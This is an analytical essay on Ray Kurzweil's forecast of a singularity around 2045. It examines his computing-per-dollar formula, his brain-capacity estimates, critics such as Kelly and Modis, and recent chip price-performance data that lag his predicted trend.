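# Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045, and whether exponential trends make the present special

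## What Kurzweil predicted, and what the dispute is about

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and Google researcher, known for early work on machines that read text and recognise speech. Since 2005 he has predicted that a "singularity", a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life, will come around 2045. He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. He gets the date by extending one such trend, the growth in computing power per dollar.

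Biologists, economists and programmers have all objected to parts of Kurzweil's forecast. One objection, which the writer Kevin Kelly has pressed hardest, is about whether any exponential trend can single out a date as special, whether 2045 or the present.

### The forecast and its wording

Kurzweil gives two dates. By 2029, he expects a computer to pass the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil first gave this date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives it as the end of the 2020s, and the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), gives 2029 again. Kurzweil also has a bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers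 much harder than the usual ones.

In 2005, Kurzweil took passing the test to mean having intelligence that nobody could distinguish from a human's. By 2024 he was claiming more. In an interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by ZME Science, he defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better, and he expected it to arrive at the same time as human-level AI. He allowed that for a few years after 2029 AI might still trail the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, so a shortfall in those skills in 2030 would not refute his forecast.

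The later date, 2045, is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and he has held to it for two decades. TIME ran a cover story on the prediction in 2011, and he still stood by it in 2024. His account of what happens in that year has been less consistent. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), a set of questions and answers about the first book, he described machines that match human intelligence and tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain that join human and machine intelligence. He called this "the precursor". He said the singularity itself would come later, once machine intelligence had redesigned itself in ever quicker cycles and unenhanced people could no longer follow the progress.

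The 2024 book focuses on the joining of minds and machines. Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. He predicts that the artificial part of a mind will then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 the expansion will have reached "many millions-fold". He now uses "singularity" to mean this expansion. The two accounts are compatible, since the 2005 book also treats the singularity as the culmination of a merger, but they differ in emphasis, and a reader checking the forecast in 2045 would look for different things depending on which book they used.

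The size of the change is less clear. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. His 2024 figure is in the millions. Part of the difference is that the 2005 figure compares one year's production of machines with the whole human race, while the 2024 figure compares an enhanced mind with the same mind unenhanced. But that doesn't fully explain the gap, because a billion times all human intelligence, divided equally among all humans, would still give each person a billion times their own. Kurzweil has also applied the larger number to people directly. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as expecting humans to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. On that wording, he has reduced the predicted increase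 by a factor of up to a thousand without changing the date.

### What "singularity" means

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a function has no defined value, often because the function grows without limit near that point. Kurzweil illustrates it with y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows past any finite number, and at zero it is undefined. A growth curve has a finite-time singularity if it goes to infinity at a particular date. Exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it is still finite in every year.

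Kurzweil acknowledges this in both books. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so extreme that, to people without enhancement, they would look like a tear in history. In 2024 he called "singularity" a metaphor, chosen because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend so radical a shift. He takes the metaphor from physics as much as from mathematics, since nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, the surface from which no light escapes. Arguing that nothing in technology can become infinite therefore doesn't count against his forecast.

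The idea of machines that improve themselves is older than Kurzweil's forecast. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument does not depend on an exponential trend, and would hold even if computing had improved irregularly until someone built the first such machine. Kurzweil includes Good's loop in his own account, but in a smaller role. He thinks innovation has been accelerating since life began billions of years ago, first in biological evolution and then in technology. In his account, people cannot think fast enough to sustain this acceleration forever, but it can continue once machines take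 over.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" and used it to mean a limit to prediction. The Long Now Foundation recounts that in his stories from the mid-1980s, characters find that humanity vanished from the Earth just as innovations that once took years were arriving in days. They call the event the Singularity, a place "where extrapolation breaks down". In a 1993 essay, *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the steady trend in computer hardware. In the slides of a later talk, Vinge (2005) explains that what lies beyond the transition is harder to know or predict than what came before, and that nothing need become infinite.

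Vinge and Kurzweil both extrapolate up to the singularity, but they disagree about whether anyone can forecast beyond it. Vinge holds that the old models stop working there. Kurzweil admits that he finds it difficult to look past that point, but still forecasts that by 2100 the artificial part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided mind. They also differ over speed. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than a hundred hours, from a soft one, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. He listed Kurzweil's book under the soft kind. The year 2045 is better read as a marker within a long transition than as the date of a sudden change.

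### Exponential growth on two scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If the quantity starts at $Q_0$ and has doubling time $T$, then after a time $t$ it stands at

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

How exponential growth looks on a chart depends on the vertical axis. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal factors on a log scale, so on a log scale the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and its first twenty years are plotted on two charts, one with each scale, both ten centimetres high.

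| Year | Quantity | Height on the linear chart | Height on the log chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 8 | 16 | 0.16 cm | 4 cm |
| 12 | 64 | 0.63 cm | 6 cm |
| 16 | 256 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear chart, the line stays near the bottom for more than half its length and then rises steeply. People call this apparent turning point the knee of the curve. On the log chart, the same numbers make a straight line that climbs two centimetres every four years. Its slope is the growth rate, here about 41 per cent a year. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a linear plot with the knee labelled, and his 2024 book opens with a roughly straight log plot of the computing power that a dollar bought from 1939 to 2023.

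Doubling times also make it easy to check one figure against another. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was finishing the book as it did in 2005. That is about 13.5 doublings in the eighteen years to 2023, or one every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book.

A slower doubling time may explain the missing factor of a thousand. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technologies at about a year, which gives forty doublings by 2045. At sixteen months each, there would be only thirty. Ten fewer doublings is a factor of 1,024, about the ratio of a billion to a million. The match may be a coincidence, and "many millions" is too loose a phrase to make it strong evidence. But the forecast leaves unclear whether the date or the level reached defines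 the singularity, which matters for whether 2045 should stand out. If Kurzweil had kept the original level and let the date change, forty doublings at the slower pace would have put the singularity in about 2058. Keeping 2045 means accepting a lower level.

### Three senses of "special"

People may call a moment special because of the shape of the curve, the consequences of the level the curve has reached, or the moment's place in history as a whole. Kurzweil makes all three kinds of claim, sometimes within a page of each other.

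Some of Kurzweil's claims place the present at a bend in an exponential curve. In 2005 he wrote that the pace of innovation and the capacity of information technology were both beginning to reach the knee of the curve. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. "We're at the knee of the curve", he told an audience in another recent talk, transcribed on the website LifeArchitect as *Ray Kurzweil*. These claims are about the curve's shape, so one can assess them without knowing what it measures. However, in 2005 he defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, which also depends on how the trend affects people.

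Kurzweil tells a parable about a man who watches over a lake where the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than one per cent of the water, so he goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The pads grew at the same proportional rate while he was away as before he left. Those weeks were different because of the size of the lake, which has nothing to do with how lilies grow. A threshold is a level like this, set by something outside the growth curve, at which the consequences change. For computing, the obvious candidate is the capacity of the human brain.

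The singularity could matter enormously and still be one of many such thresholds in history. In his 2005 slides, Vinge compared it to the printing press, agriculture and fire, but decided that the rise of humankind among the animals came closest. History has seen several events like the printing press but very few like the rise of humankind, so how much the singularity would set the present apart depends on which it resembles. Kurzweil explicitly ranks the present above other periods, calling these years the most "momentous" of all. One can reach a similar view without a growth curve. Vinge's slides quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who, writing about the dangers humanity faces, thought it might be no exaggeration to call the here and now the most crucial place in space and time apart from the big bang.

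The dispute over 2045 is mostly about whether the shape of the exponential curve matters or the level it reaches. Kelly and the critics who share his view argue that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, flat behind and steep ahead. A singularity will therefore seem near to anyone who extrapolates, in whatever year they do it, so the fact that it seems near today is not evidence that it is. Kurzweil agrees that the curve is smooth, but replies that technology following it can still reach a level at which the world changes, and that the date when this happens is real.

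## How the date 2045 is calculated

Kurzweil gets the date 2045 from a calculation that anyone can repeat. He estimates how much computing power a thousand dollars will buy in a given year, then uses that to estimate how much the world's total spending on computing will buy. He divides the result by the computing power of all human brains, and places the singularity in the year when this ratio reaches a billion. He published most of the inputs, and the theory behind them, in an essay four years before his 2005 book.

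### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the theory as a list of premises. In condensed form they are:

1. In an evolutionary process, each stage supplies the methods for making the next. Better methods lead to still better ones sooner, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed or value for money, therefore rise exponentially too.
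3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of growth, so that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology is a continuation of it.
5. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, gives exponential growth only until its potential runs out. A new method then takes over, and the growth continues.

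Premise 5 is Kurzweil's answer to the common objection that exponential growth always runs into a limit. Rabbits arriving in Australia multiply exponentially for a while, then run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method, whose progress follows an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. His example is Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. But he counts it as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He also thinks evolutionary processes don't run short of inputs as rabbits do, because each stage adds to the stock of tools and a changing environment keeps supplying new options.

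This is weaker support than the rest of the list. Using tools to build better tools explains why progress might speed up, but it doesn't guarantee that a new method will be ready when an old one reaches its limit. To argue that one will be, Kurzweil relies on the historical record, which contained four such transitions when he wrote.

Kurzweil means the law to cover all technology, and he also applies it to the overall pace of change. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives a similar figure, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. But progress has no agreed unit, and Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on computing power per dollar, which people can measure, rather than on this estimate.

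### Forty-nine machines and a formula

Kurzweil's evidence on computing is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each one he worked out how many calculations per second (cps) a thousand dollars would buy, adjusting for inflation. He plotted the results on a log scale, and the points curved upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001 he put the doubling time at one year.

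Growth whose rate itself rises exponentially is called double exponential growth. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the machines has this form. If $P$ is the number of cps that $1,000 buys in year $y$, then

$$P(y) = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} \;-\; 11}$$

In 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, which gives 1, so the exponent is 6 × 1 − 11 = −5. A thousand dollars then bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The same steps give the other rows below, and the slope of the curve gives the doubling time at each date.

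| Year | 3.4 to the power (year − 1900)/100 | Exponent of 10 | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | −5 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 4.51 | 16.03 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 6.19 | 26.16 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The formula fits the doubling times Kurzweil quotes, giving an average of 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. It also roughly fits a comparison in his 2005 book between the IBM 7094 he used as a student in 1967 and his $2,000 computer of 2004. Kurzweil counted 24 doublings in computing power per dollar over those 37 years, and the formula gives 26.

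Kurzweil estimates the capacity of one human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that of the human race, counted as ten billion brains, at 2 × 10²⁶. In the essay he expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and that of the human race around 2049. The formula gives late 2023 and early 2049. He also expected one cent to buy the same capacities in 2037 and 2059, and the formula reproduces those dates too.

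The later dates depend heavily on the shrinking doubling time. If it had stopped shrinking in 2000 and stayed at 1.2 years, a thousand dollars would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2027 instead of Kurzweil's 2023, but the human race's worth only in about 2068 instead of 2049. The doubling time did shrink in his twentieth-century data, but most of the effect on the forecast comes from assuming that it keeps shrinking for half a century beyond the last machine on the chart.

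For the figures from 2000 onward, Kurzweil also assumes that the calculations are the simple kind used in neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, and that these cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary calculations. He estimates that this makes the dates about six years earlier. Without it, the date for one brain would be closer to 2029 than 2023.

### The feedback model

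Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model of why the curve bends. Let $V$ be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $t$ time. The model has two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because people use computers to design better ones:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

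Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1 c_2 W$, so knowledge grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. To get the bend, Kurzweil adds premise 3. He supposes that spending on computing, $N$, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to $N$ times $V$.

Kurzweil made a mistake in solving this version in 2001. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for his constants, the growing part of his printed solution has the form $(a^{bt})^{ct}$, which he describes as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so

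$$(a^{bt})^{ct} = a^{bc\,t^2}$$

On a log scale, this curve is a parabola. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The two curves can look alike for a few decades and then diverge widely.

His equations do lead to a double exponential when solved correctly. If spending grows as $e^{gt}$ and $k$ collects the constants, then

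$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{gt} W$$

Dividing by $W$ shows that the growth rate of knowledge is $k e^{gt}$, which rises exponentially. Adding up that growth from time 0 gives

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{k}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)\right]$$

where $W_0$ is the knowledge at the start. In the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil prints a solution of this form, so he had put the mistake right by then. It never affected the dates either, because the fitted formula was already a true double exponential.

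A bigger problem is that the model requires spending on computing to have grown far more slowly than it did. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is $k e^{gt}$ and spending is proportional to $e^{gt}$, so if spending doubles, the growth rate must double too. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of only 3.4 per century, or 1.7 over 44 years, so spending should have risen by the same factors. Yet in the same book Kurzweil reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 per cent a year from 1958 to 2002, which is more than a thousandfold over those 44 years. Chips are only part of what people spend on computing, and the revenue figure may include some inflation, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

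His spending forecast has the same consequence. He expected spending to rise about tenfold by 2030, which in the model would cut a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. He has never predicted doubling that fast. The equations produce a curve of the right shape, but something missing from them must have cancelled nearly all the effect of extra spending. One possible cause is that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out. So the model gives little independent reason to expect the bend to continue, and the forecast rests on the fitted curve.

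### How much computing a brain does

To compare computers with people, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's speed in cps. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives the 2 × 10¹⁶ cps used above.

By 2005 he preferred to ask how much computing it takes to do the same job as a part of the brain, and then to scale up. Kurzweil gives three such estimates in the book:

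- The roboticist Hans Moravec looked at the part of the retina that detects edges and motion. He reckoned that it makes ten million detections a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, which is a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of tissue, so the whole brain comes to about 10¹⁴.
- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole.
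- Researchers at the University of Texas simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, using about 10⁸ cps. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be conservative. He also gives a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating the details inside each neuron, which he thinks might be necessary to copy a particular person's mind but not to achieve ordinary human-level intelligence.

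Kurzweil takes the agreement between the estimates as a sign that they are about right. It is some evidence, since the methods differ. But all three extrapolate from a small region that researchers understand fairly well, mostly one that handles sensation or movement, on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs the same amount of computing per gram or per neuron. If reasoning or language needs far more, all three estimates are too low. The 10¹⁶ figure allows for an error of a factor of 10 to 100.

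None of these figures shows whether people will know what programs to run. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to an essay by Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) stressed that 10¹⁶ cps refers only to hardware. For software, he argued separately that within about twenty years researchers would work out how the brain's regions operate. In his 2005 book, he expected the hardware for one brain to cost $1,000 by about 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, which gave him his date of 2029 for human-level AI.

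### From computing power to 2045

The step from one brain to the singularity takes up only a few paragraphs of the 2005 book. Kurzweil compares the computing power that the world will produce in a year with the capacity of all living human brains. If $P$ is the cps that $1,000 buys and $S$ is the world's yearly spending on computing in dollars, then the ratio is

$$R = \frac{P \times S/1{,}000}{10^{16} \times 10^{10}}$$

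Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps), based on 10¹⁶ cps per brain and ten billion brains. He assumes that annual world spending on computation will rise from the $100 billion or more spent when he was writing to $1 trillion by 2030, which is a billion lots of $1,000.

Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s. A year's production of computers is then a billion times that, or 10²⁶ cps. This equals the computing capacity of the whole human race, so $R$, the ratio of the two, is 1. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps. A year's production is then 10³⁵ cps and $R$ is a billion, which is why he picks 2045 as the date.

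Kurzweil places the singularity later than the early 2030s, when he expects machines to match humans, because he thinks the computing of that period will not yet amount to a profound expansion of human intelligence. He holds this view even though he says in the book that machines with merely equal capacity would be more powerful than humans, since they always run at their peak and can share what they learn. In his talk *The Singularity*, given a few years before the book, he had already put the crossover at around 2030 and the singularity shortly before the middle of the century.

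That is reasonable. The number of human brains more than doubled in the second half of the twentieth century, and nobody calls that a singularity, so adding computing equal to all human brains might not be one either. But this only shows that the right ratio is above 1, and it could be a thousand or a million. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, objects in its reconstruction of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that Kurzweil never explains why the change should come at a billion. The group suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. In that case, 2045 is the latest date to expect the change, if the curve holds.

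AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computing power made in one year, when he should compare the total in use with the total in human heads. This matters little, because if production doubles every eight months, as his formula implies for the 2040s, all the computers ever made have only about 1.6 times the capacity of those made in the latest year. AI Impacts also notes that he argues software will improve quickly but doesn't measure its progress in years, so his calculation doesn't show that it will be ready by 2045. This gap is more serious, because computers with a billion times humanity's computing power would have a billion times its intelligence only if the software existed to use it.

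The pace between his two dates is also faster than his own figures support. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps takes about thirty doublings. Fitting them between 2031 and 2045 requires one every five or six months, but the 2001 formula gives doubling times of eight to ten months in that period. The starting figure is probably too cautious. Kurzweil adds that $1,000 will probably buy 10²⁰ cps in the early 2030s if people use specialised chips and borrow idle computers over the internet. Starting from there requires only twenty doublings, one every eight months or slightly longer, which fits the formula. But then the machines added each year in the early 2030s would already have a thousand times humanity's computing capacity, and he would still have to explain why that change isn't profound enough to count as the singularity.

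By the 2001 formula alone, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps in late 2048. In 2045 it buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, which makes the ratio 24 million. At such growth rates, shifting the date by less than four years changes the amount of computation $1,000 buys by a factor of about forty.

### How far the date can move

The same property makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in its inputs. If either the brain estimate or the ratio in the formula for $R$ is ten times too low, the singularity comes later by the time computing takes to grow by another factor of ten.

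In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calculated that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-one. The delays grow slowly because he expected each further thousandfold increase in computing power to take less time than the one before.

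The table shows how far the date moves for smaller and larger changes. The middle column applies the 2001 formula from late 2048, when the formula reaches 10²⁶ cps. Its delays are slightly shorter than Kurzweil's because growth is faster by then than in the 2020s. The last column assumes a steady doubling time of two and a half years, which is closer to how fast recent chips have improved.

| Change in the brain estimate or the ratio | Shift on Kurzweil's formula | Shift at a 2.5-year doubling time |
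|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times lower | 6.9 years earlier | 25 years earlier |
| 10 times lower | 2.2 years earlier | 8.3 years earlier |
| 10 times higher | 2.2 years later | 8.3 years later |
| 1,000 times higher | 6.4 years later | 25 years later |

Kurzweil is right that his forecast does not need a precise figure for the brain's computing power, provided that growth is as fast as he expects. His estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second. His formula gives a date of 2044 for the lowest estimate and 2055 for the highest, a difference of eleven years. With a doubling time of two and a half years, the difference would be more than forty years.

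The same is true of the ratio, for which Kurzweil has used several numbers. In the chapter where he derives the billion, he also describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions. The publisher's text for his 2024 book gives a million, for a single mind. The calculation gives about 2042 for a ratio of a million, late 2048 for a billion and 2055 for a trillion. "Around 2045" covers the first two dates and nearly covers the third. At the slower pace, the dates for a million and a trillion would be fifty years apart, so the unexplained choice of ratio would matter much more.

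The growth rate matters more than any of these inputs. Personal computers ran at a little over 10⁹ cps in 2005, so reaching 10²⁶ cps takes about 56 doublings. $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2061 at the one-year doubling time Kurzweil gave in 2005, or in about 2080 at the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book. Reaching the billionfold ratio by 2045 would require an average doubling time of less than nine months over the forty years from 2005.

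## Whether the trend has held, and whether it leads to intelligence

Kurzweil's date depends on three assumptions: that computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially, that its growth rate keeps rising, and that enough computing power leads to intelligence. He published the formula in 2001, so there are now 25 years of results to test the first two against. The development of AI over the same period is evidence about the third.

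### S-curves and new methods

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts by fitting growth curves, has argued against Kurzweil's forecast since reviewing his 2005 book for an academic journal. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis claims that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve.

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. Its growth at any moment is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still left before a ceiling. If the ceiling is $M$, the midpoint comes at time $t_0$, and $a$ sets the steepness, then

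$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}$$

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential. When it has reached a fraction $p$ of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is higher by a proportion of $p/(1-p)$. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by 1 per cent. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, they differ by 15 per cent, and Modis thinks most people would agree that nobody could confuse them after that. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high.

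We therefore can't distinguish the two curves using early data, because machines built in the same year differ in value for money by far more than 1 per cent. The growth rate is a better indicator. On a logistic curve it equals $a(1-p)$, so it has fallen by a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the midpoint.

Kurzweil supports his exponentials by printing R² on his charts, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the variation in the data a fitted line accounts for. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objects that a steep line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly with each other, so a high R² doesn't show a good fit. The example is a little unfair, because if Kurzweil fitted his lines in the usual way, by minimizing the squared errors, he would never have got a flat line for steep data.

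But an exponential can fit a trend with a high R² even when growth is slowing. If the growth rate falls steadily by half over some period, the best straight line through the trend on a log scale still has an R² of 0.993. Modis found a case like this in Kurzweil's chart of US economic output. He compared an S-curve with an exponential by chi-square, which adds up the scaled squared distances between the curve and the data, so lower is better. The S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250.

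Modis also answers Kurzweil's point that new methods take over from exhausted ones, arguing that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the total levelled off.

Deciding between Kurzweil and Modis would require following a single measure through several changes of method. Kurzweil's view implies that each new method arrives in time to keep the growth rate up, while Modis's implies that later methods add less and less. Up to 2000 the record favoured Kurzweil, since computing power per dollar had grown faster after four changes of method than before them. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a study of the same kind of data, also describes growth as faster than exponential in its title, though it examines whether the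 past trends are sustainable.

Modis's own forecasts have done poorly. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and concluded that it had peaked at 72 per cent of the population. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts the figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise at most eightfold. The Intel processor at the end of his chart had about 3 billion, while Nvidia counts 208 billion on its Blackwell processor. Blackwell is a different kind of chip and joins two pieces of silicon, but each piece has more than thirty times as many transistors as the Intel processor.

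Fisher and Severini conclude that S-curves need as much scrutiny as exponentials. Modis set the ceiling for internet use too low, even though it has a natural maximum, which is everyone being online. Technology as a whole has no obvious maximum. A forecaster can know that growth must stop at some point without knowing whether it will stop before 2045, and Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about this timing.

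Kurzweil may also have chosen examples that suit his argument. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists some of the steeply rising trends in the book's second chapter: memory per dollar, processor speed, hard-drive capacity, internet hosts, genetic data and even citations in nanotechnology. But microprocessor clock speed had nearly stopped rising when the book came out. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz chip in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz.

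Kurzweil can reply that in 2001 he named speed per unit cost as the right measure, because it captures every kind of improvement. Chip designers did find other ways to increase speed per unit cost, mainly by running many calculations side by side, a change of method of the sort he predicts. But if one measure can replace another whenever a trend flattens, almost no evidence could count against the law of accelerating returns, so it is fairer to hold him to the measure he chose beforehand.

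Even Kurzweil's data on that measure may make the trend look stronger than it is. His 2001 chart used 49 "famous" machines, and machines often become famous for being ahead of their time. The chart in his 2024 book plots the best value for money achieved at each date. Modis complains that Kurzweil was careless with sources in a different chart, which shows milestones in evolution and uses data Modis had collected. Modis had warned that some of the data sets were not independent, but Kurzweil presented them as independent.

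### Computing per dollar up to 2026

Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 at the start of 2026, with a doubling time of ten and a half months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the average performance per dollar that buyers of AI chips actually got, by dividing the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them.

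Precision complicates the comparison. A chip can do more calculations per second if each number has fewer binary digits, or bits. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² of these "bit-operations" per second. Dividing by the number of bits gives an approximate figure for each level of precision:

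| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Formula's figure is higher by | Year the formula reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,260 times | 2016 |
| 8 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630 times | 2017 |
| 4 bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 315 times | 2018 |

By the end of 2025, the hardware was eight to ten years behind the formula. If Kurzweil meant dollars of about the year 2000, inflation removes nearly half of the shortfall. Using the best chip in the data instead of the average would also reduce it. That chip, Google's TPU v6e, gives about two and a half times as much computation per dollar, although its price here is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not a market price. Other adjustments would increase the shortfall, because Epoch AI leaves out the price of the server around the chip and uses the peak performance on the specification sheet, which real programs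 rarely reach.

Kurzweil's hundredfold discount for neural-network calculations matters more. AI chips are built for those calculations, so the table compares the same kind of computation. A more generous reader could remove the discount and lower the formula's figure a hundredfold, to about 10¹⁵. At 16 bits, the hardware would still fall short by a factor of thirteen.

The growth rate is also lower than Kurzweil predicted. His formula gives a rate of about 120 per cent a year for the start of 2026. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years).

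Three years is a short time, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison also shows a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has about 37 times the performance per dollar that the company's P100 had in 2016. The formula predicts an improvement of about 775 times over those nine years.

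These figures count gains from using less precise numbers, which is reasonable if AI programs work just as well with them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) holds precision fixed at 32 bits, which excludes those gains. This choice affects the measured growth rate, so forecasters who quote different doubling times for chips may be measuring different things.

Computing power per dollar doesn't appear to be nearing the ceiling Modis expects. Suppose it were on a single logistic curve, and its doubling time had lengthened from one year to 1.7 years because the ceiling was near. It would now be at about 41 per cent of the ceiling and could grow only another 2.4 times. Google's chip is already slightly past that ceiling, based on Google's own costs, and growth sped up in 2025. An exponential slower than Kurzweil predicted fits the record so far better than either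 the formula or the end of an S-curve does.

Kurzweil seems to have dropped the claim that the growth rate is rising. Kurzweil (2006) still told an audience that the growth was "double exponential", with value for money doubling every year. But the log plot in his 2024 book is roughly straight, which means the growth rate is roughly constant, and the doubling time is sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave in 2001. The formula predicts that a dollar would buy about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, but he reports 11,200 times as much.

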